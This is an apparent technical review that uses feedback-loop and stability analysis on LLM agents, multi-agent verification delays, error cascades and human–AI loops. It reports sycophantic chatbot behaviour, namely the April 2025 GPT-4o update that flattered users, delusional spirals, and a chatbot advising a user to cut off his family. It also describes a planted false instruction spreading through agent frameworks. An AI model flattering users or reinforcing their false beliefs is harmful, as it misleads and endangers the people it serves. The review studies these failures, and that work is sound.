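The simulations use a plant with two state variables and two controllers, each stable on its own. They don't include a language model. In one run, the agent adapted at a speed of 0.15, switched controllers at most once every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. This was 0.217 under the budget, and the state settled to zero. In the other run, the agent adapted at a speed of 3.5, switched at most once every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. This exceeded the budget by 4.662, and the state diverged.

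In the unstable run, adaptation alone used 2.8 and switching alone 1.97, each several times the budget, so this comparison doesn't show harmless mechanisms combining to do harm. A separate set of simulations is more relevant because it shows that the loop needs a longer dwell time as the delay grows. With no delay, the condition predicts a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds, while the paper gives the simulated boundary as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another.

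The constants are also doubtful. Eslami and Yu estimated γ from the two controllers' equations but left out the delayed term in the simulated plant. That term acts even when the delay is zero, and including it lowers the slower controller's decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10 per second. At that rate, the stable run would fail the condition. The theorem is unaffected, but two runs with an inaccurate γ are weak evidence that the budget reliably predicts instability before it becomes visible.

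Eslami and Yu also propose hysteresis as a fix. The agent computes a score comparing two options and switches only when the score passes a threshold h on the other side of zero. If the score can change by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. In the example, with no adaptation or delay and M equal to 1, h must exceed about 0.65.

Hysteresis works only if the score changes smoothly. One new message can reverse a language model's preference at once, and then a threshold can't guarantee a minimum time between switches. Software outside the model could use a timer to enforce this dwell time, but the agent would sometimes keep a bad tool or plan for too long.

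Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for decision processes that involve large language models. An engineer would need a V that shrinks in every configuration the agent could choose, and a limit on how much each change of memory, tool or goal can increase it. V might resemble energy for a robot arm, but it has no obvious equivalent for a conversation or a code base. When different agents control the adaptation, the switching and the delays, none of them can check the condition alone, so they need a supervisor or an agreed division of the budget.

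### The guarantees that exist

*Large Language Models in the Loop* finds that the available guarantees depend mainly on the model's role. They are strongest when the model writes a controller or specification offline and engineers verify the result before use. The proof then covers the finished controller, and the model cannot change anything during operation.

In a supervisory role, a language model sets targets, limits or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs the fast loop. A safety filter can correct any command that would take the plant out of a permitted region, but it needs a model of the plant and a region that the available actuators can keep the plant in. When a language model plans or acts directly, protection has to come from outside monitors.

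For supervision, the survey proposes what it calls "a design template, not a theorem", which treats a mistaken output from the model as a disturbance. If the conventional loop keeps its errors bounded under bounded disturbances, and the model is sufficiently unlikely to make large mistakes, the plant should stay near its target. How near depends on the size of the mistakes and the time between updates.

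That argument works for a wrong target but not, in general, for a wrong gain, and the survey includes gains among the parameters a model may set. In the one-number loop, a target that is 2 degrees too high leaves the room 2 degrees too warm. If the model instead sets k to 2.5, the resulting disturbance grows in proportion to the error, and the loop goes unstable. The same kind of gain error destabilizes Doyle's controller. A supervisor that sets gains therefore needs hard limits on them, and one that switches between controllers also needs a dwell time. The survey reports that stability across switches triggered by a language model remains largely unanalysed.

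The probability of a large mistake also has to be estimated. For this, the survey points to conformal prediction, which uses a model's record on past cases to decide when the model should defer to a person. The method assumes that new cases resemble the past ones, but an agent that has since rewritten its memory or changed its tools may make different mistakes.

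## Corrections that arrive late in groups of language-model agents

Developers often have one language-model agent check another's work. The first agent keeps working during the check and may pass its mistake on to others. By the time the correction arrives, the error is several steps old. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) examines whether late corrections can make a group of agents' beliefs oscillate around the truth instead of settling on it.

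### The limit on a late correction

In the one-number loop, a delay of one step lowers the limit on the loop gain from 2 to 1. For a delay of d steps and a plant gain of 1, the loop is

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d).

Late corrections overshoot because they continue after the error has gone. With k = 0.5, d = 5 and an error that has stood at 1 for some time, the first two corrections remove the error, but the next four still respond to its old value and drive it to −2.

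To find the largest stable k, look for errors of the form e(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number. Substituting this into the loop gives

zᵈ(z − 1) = −k.

The loop is stable if every solution z has a length below 1. For k just above zero, one solution lies near 1 − k and any others lie near zero, so the loop is stable. As k rises, stability ends when a solution first reaches length 1. Write θ for the angle of that solution, which is how far the oscillation advances at each step. Both sides of the equation must match in length and in angle:

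- The length of z − 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), so k = 2 sin(θ/2).
- The angle of zᵈ is dθ, the angle of z − 1 is θ/2 + π/2, and the angle of −k is π. Therefore dθ + θ/2 + π/2 = π, which gives θ = π/(2d + 1).

Angles that differ by a full turn also match, but they need a larger θ and so a larger k. The loop is therefore stable when

0 < k < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

Itkin proves that it never becomes stable again at a higher k.

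| Delay d, in steps | Loop is stable for k below | Length of one swing at the limit, in steps | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. A later section uses this formula to calculate the margin of a working agent.

### A debate with a late verifier

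In Itkin's model, each agent holds a numerical belief about a claim. Some agents, called correctors, have verified evidence and always hold the true value. The others revise their beliefs in rounds, and e(t) lists their errors:

e(t+1) = (I − ηL)·e(t) − ηκ·e(t−d) + η·g.

- The term (I − ηL)·e(t) is the debate. Each agent moves towards the agents it listens to, including any correctors, at a rate set by η. The matrix L records who listens to whom.
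- The term −ηκ·e(t−d) is the verifier's correction. It has strength κ and responds to the errors of d rounds ago.
- The term η·g is a constant push from faulty agents that never give up a wrong belief.

The model adapts *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier paper about institutions that regulate agents after a delay. A later section covers that paper.

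If influence between agents is mutual and the verifier corrects everyone equally strongly, the equation splits into separate loops. Each loop describes one pattern of errors across the group, called a mode. Leaving out the constant push, the size x of a mode follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d),

where k = ηκ and a is the factor by which debate alone changes the mode in one round. When a is 1, this is the loop from the derivation above.

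For example, suppose two agents listen to each other and to one corrector, with η = 0.2. Each round of debate multiplies their errors by a factor a, which is 0.8 if both have the same error and 0.4 if their errors are opposite. For a delay of two rounds, the limit on k is the positive solution of k² + a·k = 1, which is 0.677 for the shared error and 0.820 for the opposite errors. The group's limit is the lower value, 0.677. Debate shrinks the shared error only because the agents listen to the corrector. As they listen to it less, a for the shared error approaches 1 and the limit falls towards 0.618.

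The delay also limits how much the verifier can correct for a constant push. If faulty agents push both agents equally, the lasting error is g/(1 + κ). Since k must stay below 0.677, κ must stay below about 3.4, so the verifier can remove at most 77% of the error that would remain without it.

The result changes if messages between the agents also arrive two rounds late. The debate then adds to the delayed gain, and the total for each mode has to stay below 0.618. Debate already contributes 0.6 for opposite errors, the mode it corrected fastest, so this mode sets the limit and leaves only 0.018 for the verifier. The first version of the paper called equal delays the least stable arrangement, but the revised version of September 2026, which has a different title, withdraws this as a general rule.

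The model assumes that influence is mutual, so it does not cover one-way pipelines in which one agent writes, another checks and a third rewrites. It also assumes that debate works by averaging, which can never move a belief outside the range of the agents' starting beliefs. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that beliefs in some language-model families leave that range, so a linear averaging rule cannot describe their debates.

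### Agents told to follow a late correction

To test the model, Itkin asked groups of language-model agents to estimate eight quantities with known values. In each round, a separate program calculated a suggested answer for each agent, equal to the agent's current estimate minus α times the error in an earlier estimate. Itkin prompted the agents to follow this suggestion and their peers' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge.

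The main comparison used α = 0.5 with delays of zero and five rounds. The first version gave these as one and six, but a later check of the code found the mistake. An agent that followed the rule exactly would halve its error every round with no delay. With a five-round delay it would be unstable, because 0.5 is well above the limit of 0.285.

For five of the six open models tested, 96% to 100% of the long-delay runs had errors on both sides of the true value, compared with at most 4% of the short-delay runs. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, overshot in 58% of long-delay runs and in no short-delay runs. For Qwen3.6-35B, the typical swing in the group's average estimate was almost five times as large at the longer delay. The five models other than Mistral-Nemo showed more variability at the longer delay on all eight questions.

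The revised paper calls this comparison exploratory because the original plan was to analyse only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount. Under that plan, two of the five models had no short-delay runs left to compare. The archive also lacks the models' full responses, so nobody can check how accurately the program extracted numbers from them.

Overshoot is also a weak test of the predicted limit. With a delay of five rounds and α = 0.2, an exact follower would be stable but still swing from an error of 1 to −0.6 before settling. At α = 0.5, one full swing takes about 19 rounds, so the 21-round runs were too short to show whether the swings persist.

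The program supplied the true value, the strength of the correction and the delay, so the experiment imposed the feedback loop that the theory describes. The results show that language-model agents can reproduce an instability built into a correction rule, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows such a rule or oscillates.

### Four hundred factual questions

In a separate fact-checking study in September 2026, Itkin used 200 questions from each of two collections, PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. Three agents answered each question alongside four simulated peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the same model acted as verifier, using a short passage of evidence. It corrected the agents either immediately or after five rounds.

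Itkin intended to measure how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated in the second half of each run. However, the agents could decline to answer, and a declined answer is neither right nor wrong. Only 18 of the 400 questions had complete scores for that half under both delays. Itkin therefore calculated the smallest and largest effects that any way of filling the gaps could produce. The average change in fluctuation, measured as a standard deviation, could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21 for PsiloQA and from −0.14 to 0.13 for TruthfulQA, so it is unclear from the study whether delay increased or reduced the fluctuation.

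A further analysis counted only answers that reviewers had labelled wrong. The fluctuation in their share rose by about 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA, and both 95% intervals included zero. A large effect on these errors therefore looks unlikely in this set-up, but Itkin chose the analysis after seeing earlier results and does not treat it as proof that fact-checking is stable.

The first version of the paper went further and claimed that factual debates could not oscillate in this way. It argued that a correction could not overshoot because an answer's error cannot fall below zero. The revision gives a counterexample. If wrong peers add 1 to the error each round and the correction subtracts the error from one round earlier, the error can cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1 forever without going below zero.

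### Errors that spread and stay

A group can also fail because an error spreads and nobody removes it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an infection. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts an error after reading one message that contains it, and r the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

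β·ρ > r.

The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. If three agents all read one another, ρ is 2. The error grows when messages going round the network create more believers than the group loses, which is a loop-gain condition. For groups in which agents broadcast to one another, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and r = 0.025. With three such agents, the error would at first grow by about 70% a round.

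A strictly one-way chain of agents has no loop, so its ρ is zero and it never meets the condition. An error can still pass from the first agent to the last. Some error cascades are therefore simple transmission, and stability theory does little to explain them.

Xie and colleagues also planted one false notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of six software frameworks for connecting agents, every agent came to rely on it, including in set-ups with a reviewer. This result probably overstates how far ordinary mistakes spread, because agents have good reason to trust their instructions. When they put a bare false claim in an ordinary message instead, it usually reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs.

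The spread also depended on where the error started. In one framework with a central supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor spread to all the agents, while the infection rate was 9.7% when the error started with an ordinary worker. Later corrections also left more contaminated work, about 1 round's worth when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 rounds' worth when it came at step 6. But that count covers work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if errors corrected late were just as easy to fix.

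Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised earlier agents' answers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The rate at which errors spread depends on the agents, their instructions and the kind of error, so no single rate fits both sets of experiments.

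Measuring agents one at a time may help predict the result for a particular group. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combined the responses according to who passes work to whom. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit.

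When debates fail, the agents often become more confident in a wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the agents' stated confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with a correct one. Most failures occurred in debates that lasted several rounds, although this may be because harder questions take longer to settle.

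*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the errors that caused them. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before a symptom appeared. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. A faster verifier would not have helped much in such runs if it started only when the symptom appeared.

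### A model that corrects itself

The simplest correction loop has one model reviewing its own answers. Suppose that a fraction p of the answers are right. In each round, the model corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction γ of the right ones. The new accuracy is

p + c·(1 − p) − γ·p.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that a round helps only if c, the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers, is greater than γ·p/(1 − p), where γ is the rate at which it spoils right answers and p is its accuracy. At 75% accuracy, c must be more than three times γ, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times γ. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

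The same arithmetic applies when one model receives help from another. In Reitich's experiment with 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 saw worked solutions from a Mistral model. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, call the same condition a stability threshold, but it determines whether the next round will raise accuracy, not whether the loop is stable. If c and γ stay the same, accuracy moves towards c/(c + γ), and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − c − γ. This is the one-number loop with a loop gain of c + γ. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so the gain cannot exceed 2 and accuracy cannot swing ever more widely. It can still settle below its starting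 point. At Llama's rates, repeated rounds would lower accuracy to about 59%.

Individual answers can still flip back and forth while the average settles. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) gave GPT-4, now an old model, up to three chances to revise its answers to 440 reasoning tasks. When the prompt only asked it to reconsider, it changed its answer and then changed it back in 14.5% of tasks. A system that diagnosed the type of error, stopped when revisions no longer helped and restored earlier versions reduced this to 3.6%. With so few revisions, these reversals could be random variation in the model's answers, so they are weak evidence of oscillation in the control-theory sense.

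### Lag in the software around the model

The methods that restored earlier answers in the last experiment were part of the harness, the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the delay in correcting an agent is also a property of the harness. It defines control lag as the number of steps from when the harness detects a problem, such as a failed tool call, to when the correction reaches the model. Until then, the model keeps acting on bad information. A better model may cause fewer problems, but it cannot respond to a correction the harness has not yet delivered.

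The paper supports its wider claim about harnesses with benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the first harness. These scores show that the harness affects performance, but they do not isolate the effect of lag.

The definition also leaves out the time before anyone detects the problem. The unused evidence in the Magentic-One runs suggests that this delay depends partly on the model, since a more capable one might have noticed the contradiction itself. The model's response time also adds to the lag. *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats it as a delay in the loop, and treats a failed call as a lost signal during which the controller keeps its previous setting. Total lag therefore depends on both the model and the harness, although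 the harness determines how corrections are scheduled.

Changing only the timing of corrections can make a large difference. Suppose that, in the loop with a five-step delay, the harness waits until the effect of each correction is visible before applying the next. Each correction then responds to the present error, and the limit on k rises from 0.285 back to 2. With k = 0.5, the error halves every six steps instead of swinging more and more widely. Waiting works well only if the error doesn't change in the meantime. If other agents keep spreading it, the harness also has to stop them from using the doubtful claim until the check is finished.

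## People in the loop

When an AI agent deals with a person, the person is part of the plant and adapts to the agent. People push harder on a machine that feels sluggish, and they check an adviser less once they find it reliable. Either response changes the loop gain while the loop is running, whereas a motor that loses 20% of its power stays weak until someone repairs it. Engineers have studied this adaptation since the 1960s in pilots, who are part of the plant for anyone designing an aircraft's control software.

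### How pilots adjust their own gain

A pilot holding an aircraft level watches the error in its attitude and moves the stick to reduce it. Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, found that pilots adjust themselves so that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same way, even when the aircraft differ. His crossover model describes the loop near the crossover frequency ωc, at which engineers read the phase margin. As *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) writes it,

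pilot's response × aircraft's response = ωc·e^(−τs)/s.

The factor 1/s means corrections add up over time, and τ is the pilot's effective delay, including the lag of nerves and muscles. If the stick sets the aircraft's rate of turn, the aircraft supplies the 1/s, and the pilot only has to multiply the error by a constant. If the aircraft becomes twice as responsive, the pilot halves that constant. If the stick sets an acceleration instead, the pilot has to respond to how fast the error is changing. A 1974 report by McRuer and Ezra Krendel for AGARD, a NATO research group, shows recordings for six kinds of vehicle, two of them unstable without control.

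A pilot can therefore cancel a slow change in the aircraft's gain, but not a delay. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical human delay. This delay limits ωc, because the loop is stable only if ωc·τ is below π/2. With τ = 0.2 seconds and ωc = 4 radians per second, the phase margin is 44 degrees, and the gain can almost double before the loop goes unstable.

That margin has to cover any change that happens faster than the pilot can adjust. The model doesn't specify how long the pilot takes to adjust. According to MathWorks, whose software includes the model, it is valid only near the crossover frequency and not for abrupt inputs.

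### When the aircraft cannot keep up

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive so late that they sustain the motion they are meant to stop. In the example above, about 0.2 seconds of extra delay in the aircraft is enough to cause this. The aircraft then oscillates about once every 1.6 seconds, which is within the range that the US National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) lists for pilots trying to correct an error.

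Many such oscillations are harmless. Fifteen occurred during test flights of the Saab J-35 in 1960, seven of them on a pilot's first flight in the aircraft. Letting go of the stick usually stops the motion, and practice prevents it. The dangerous cases can happen to experienced pilots when a task suddenly requires precision and they can't let go.

Limits on how fast the control surfaces can move make the danger hard to see in advance. Suppose such a limit lies between the pilot's command and an aircraft that supplies the 1/s. Small swings still die out if ωc·τ is below π/2, or 1.57. In very large swings, the surface always moves at top speed and reverses only when it reaches the position set by the pilot's delayed command. If ωc·τ is above 1, the surface reaches that position after the aircraft has passed its target, so each swing is larger than the last. For a pilot with ωc = 6 and a delay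 of 0.2 seconds, ωc·τ is 1.2, so the loop would be stable in gentle flying but unstable after a large enough disturbance.

Test pilots met this kind of fragility in an F-14 with a backup control module that cut the tail surface's top speed from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew the risk and approached a tanker in small steps. The F-14 handled well until about five feet from the refuelling basket. At contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees, before the probe came free. Recordings from a later flight with a similar event showed why the gradual approach had given no warning. In the last few feet, the pilot stopped lining up with the tanker and aimed at the basket, and the stick movements became three times as large. The most important change in the plant was this change in the pilot's behaviour, and the earlier steps had not gone close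 enough to reveal it.

*Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, a page by Systems Technology, a company that analyses these events, lists the YF-22 and the Gripen among the severe cases of the early 1990s that involved rate limits. In April 1992 a YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, began pitching up and down low over a California runway and hit it. The second Gripen crashed at Långholmen in central Stockholm during a flying display on 8 August 1993, the date given in the official Swedish investigation, Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). The pilot ejected.

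In each case the signal in the feedback loop was the error in the aircraft's attitude. The YF-22 oscillated, but the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) classes the 1993 Gripen accident as non-oscillatory, so it was closer to runaway growth. The council avoids the term "pilot-induced" because it implies that the pilot is to blame, whereas most severe events result from flaws in the aircraft's design.

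### A bias that feeds itself

A pilot tries to subtract the error. An AI system that agrees with its user, or learns from the user's mistakes, returns the error with the same sign. Suppose a judgement starts with a bias b, and each trip round the loop adds back a fraction g of the bias already there:

x(t+1) = b + g·x(t).

If g is between −1 and 1, the bias settles at b/(1 − g). This is 2b at g = 0.5, 10b at g = 0.90 and 20b at g = 0.95, so raising g from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the final bias. A short trial would hardly show the difference, because a bias that starts at zero reaches 4.1b after five rounds at g = 0.90 and 4.5b at g = 0.95.

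If g is 1 or above, the bias grows until something outside the equation stops it. If g is below −1, the bias swings from side to side, more widely each time. The factor 1/(1 − g) is the sensitivity function for a constant disturbance. At g = 0.95 it is 20, ten times the usual design limit of 2.

### Sad faces and a neural network

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured both halves of such a loop. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65.3% of the time.

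A new group of 50 people then made the same judgements, saw the network's answer after each one, and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, are the ones that matter for the loop. "More sad" made up 49.9% of these initial answers before the group began working with the network and 56.3% while they worked with it, a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.84). In the last block of trials, the share reached 61.4%.

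Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people who had learned from the first group's answers, and in two further groups they lied about who the partner was. Each group had 50 people.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers, in points | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
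| People | Network | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9, not significant | 11% |

Both the network's more consistent bias and the belief that a machine was answering made people learn the bias faster.

The signal in this loop is the bias towards answering "more sad". The network amplified that bias from 3.1 points to 15.3, a gain of about 5. People then picked up about 0.4 of the network's bias on average, and 0.75 by the last block. The gain for the round trip is therefore between 2 and 4, so the bias would keep growing until the answers couldn't lean any further. In the people-only chain, the gain was about 0.3, so a bias would settle near its original size.

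However, the experiment covers only one trip round the loop, because nobody trained a second network on the second group's answers. The network's gain also depends on how noisy its training data are. When the labels were correct apart from a 3-point lean, the network reproduced the lean without amplifying it, but when they were random with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. With clean labels, the round-trip gain would be 0.4 to 0.75, and the bias would settle at roughly 1.7 to 4 times its starting size.

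In a second task, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). In another group of 50, who worked only with that algorithm and for longer, the bias reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so the same readiness to learn from a machine can also improve judgement. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. The loop was open because these algorithms ignored the participants' answers. Only the second half of the gain, the algorithm's effect on people, therefore applies, and it was about 0.1 to 0.2.

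### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a loop of this kind in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its answers were geared to pleasing users, even at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. They validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

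OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles the k = 0.9 loop, which tolerates a higher gain or a delay but not both.

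The feedback signal in this case was approval. People tend to rate agreement highly, training on the ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a more agreeable model earns more approval. The tests before release were part of the same loop. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but these did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

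By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the ratings shifted the model or how much the shift raised the ratings, so we can't estimate the loop gain. Because the company intervened within days, we also can't tell whether sycophancy would have levelled off or kept growing over further updates. The episode shows that a test based on users' approval can favour the fault it is meant to detect.

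### A perfectly rational user

A chatbot can also reinforce a false belief within a single conversation, without any retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and assumes the chatbot is impartial. In each round the user states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match their current beliefs. With probability π, the chatbot replies with whatever evidence best supports that opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen true fact.

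In their simulations, each reply multiplies the odds for one side by 1.5, and an honest reply favours the truth 60% of the time. If p is the probability the user gives to the falsehood, one round shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the falsehood by an average of

ln 1.5 × [π(2p − 1) − 0.2(1 − π)].

The first term in the brackets is flattery and the second is honest evidence. At π = 0.5 they balance when p is 0.6, and a single misleading reply moves an undecided user from 50% to 60%. Above this tipping point, flattery has the larger effect on average. Near it, a deviation in log-odds grows by about 10% a round, a loop gain of 1.1, so the user's belief runs away towards certainty. Below the tipping point, it usually runs away towards the truth.

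Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered. The researchers cite measurements that put π at 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

They also tried two remedies. Restricting a chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that chatbots might flatter them were also safer, and they were safest with the chatbots that flattered most, because the pattern was easy to spot. For these users, a truthful flatterer did more damage than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

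Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. They prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis, rational users on average get no closer to the truth, although each grows more certain. Participants had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. They guessed three times, and the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, gave them a new example between guesses.

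With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Explicitly telling the chatbot to confirm people's guesses gave results similar to the default. The signal in this loop is the user's guess, and after three rounds users held a wrong belief slightly more firmly. Three rounds are too few to estimate a gain or to show where confidence would settle. The task was also an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to beliefs that people care about.

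### The loop gain of a delusional conversation

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between a chatbot and a user played by a language model. Paranoia in the user raised paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. The best data on real people come from chat logs donated by 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues analyzed these logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

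In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used 390,447 messages from such logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. An automated classifier labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. In their model, each such message raises the log-odds that later messages will also endorse a delusion, and this effect fades with every turn.

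We can turn their estimates into a loop gain, shown in the last column of the table. This is the number of further delusional messages that one such message leads to directly, assuming the two sides alternate and endorse delusions at their average rates.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Further delusional messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
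| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.82 |

Together, the four influences give a loop gain of 0.90 (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix they form). The most persistent pattern of delusion therefore grows to ten times the size it would have without feedback. If the chatbot's influence on itself were 7% stronger, the gain would be 0.95 and the pattern would grow twice as large. Halving the chatbot's influence on itself would lower the gain to 0.60, whereas removing its influence on the user would lower the gain only to 0.82. These results agree with Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages does most to keep a delusion going.

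The user's own messages depend less on the chatbot. On the same figures, one delusional message from the user leads to 2.6 delusional messages from the user in total, counting the first. Without the chatbot's influence, the total would be 1.6.

The gain of 0.90 is a rough average. The gain is about 0.3 at the start of a conversation, when delusional messages are rare, and about 1.2 if half of all messages on both sides are delusional. Delusional messages can therefore become more frequent for a while, but this growth has to stop as nearly all messages become delusional. The result is a large but bounded bias, and nothing in the estimates suggests oscillation.

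The data are observational, because an experiment that induced delusions would be unethical, so they can't establish cause. A conversation that stays on one topic will look as if each side is influencing itself, which would make the estimated gain too high. The classifier makes mistakes, and the 19 users are an extreme group. Most of the users whose chatbot is known used GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

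### Whether people saturate, leave or ask someone else

Real people differ from a runaway equation in ways that limit the feedback loop. Their beliefs saturate, they get bored or suspicious and leave, and they talk to friends. Most people who use chatbots do not become delusional. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases, which is tiny compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, although the count includes only cases that someone reported.

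Saturation is certain, but it may come too late to prevent harm. A bias towards answering "more sad" has to stop at 100%, and a belief has to stop at complete certainty. For a person deciding whether to stop a medicine, the harm comes well before complete certainty.

Most of the evidence on whether people leave goes against the objection. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, 16.1% of people who received random numbers failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Some may have left because the random version was harder, but the confirming chatbot did not drive people away. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic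 answers increased users' trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. Suspicion does not always make people leave. Chandra and colleagues describe two well-known cases in which users came to suspect flattery and kept spiraling.

Asking someone else should be the most effective of the three. If a person with g = 0.95 gives a tenth of the weight to an independent, unbiased friend, g falls to 0.855, and the final bias drops from 20 times the original to about 7 times. But the loop can also weaken this protection. Dohnány and colleagues argue that long chatbot relationships can increase social isolation, and Chandra and colleagues describe a user who cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

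The friend also has to be independent of the chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system that learns from many users and advises them all. Each user treats the system's view as new evidence, although it already includes their own. Confidence circulates through this loop with a gain of n·λ₁·λ₂, where n is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's view, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's view. If the gain is below 1, the group overestimates how much it knows but still finds the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group settles on a false value.

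With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But more users do not necessarily raise the gain. If the system averages their views, λ₁ is 1/n and the gain is λ₂.

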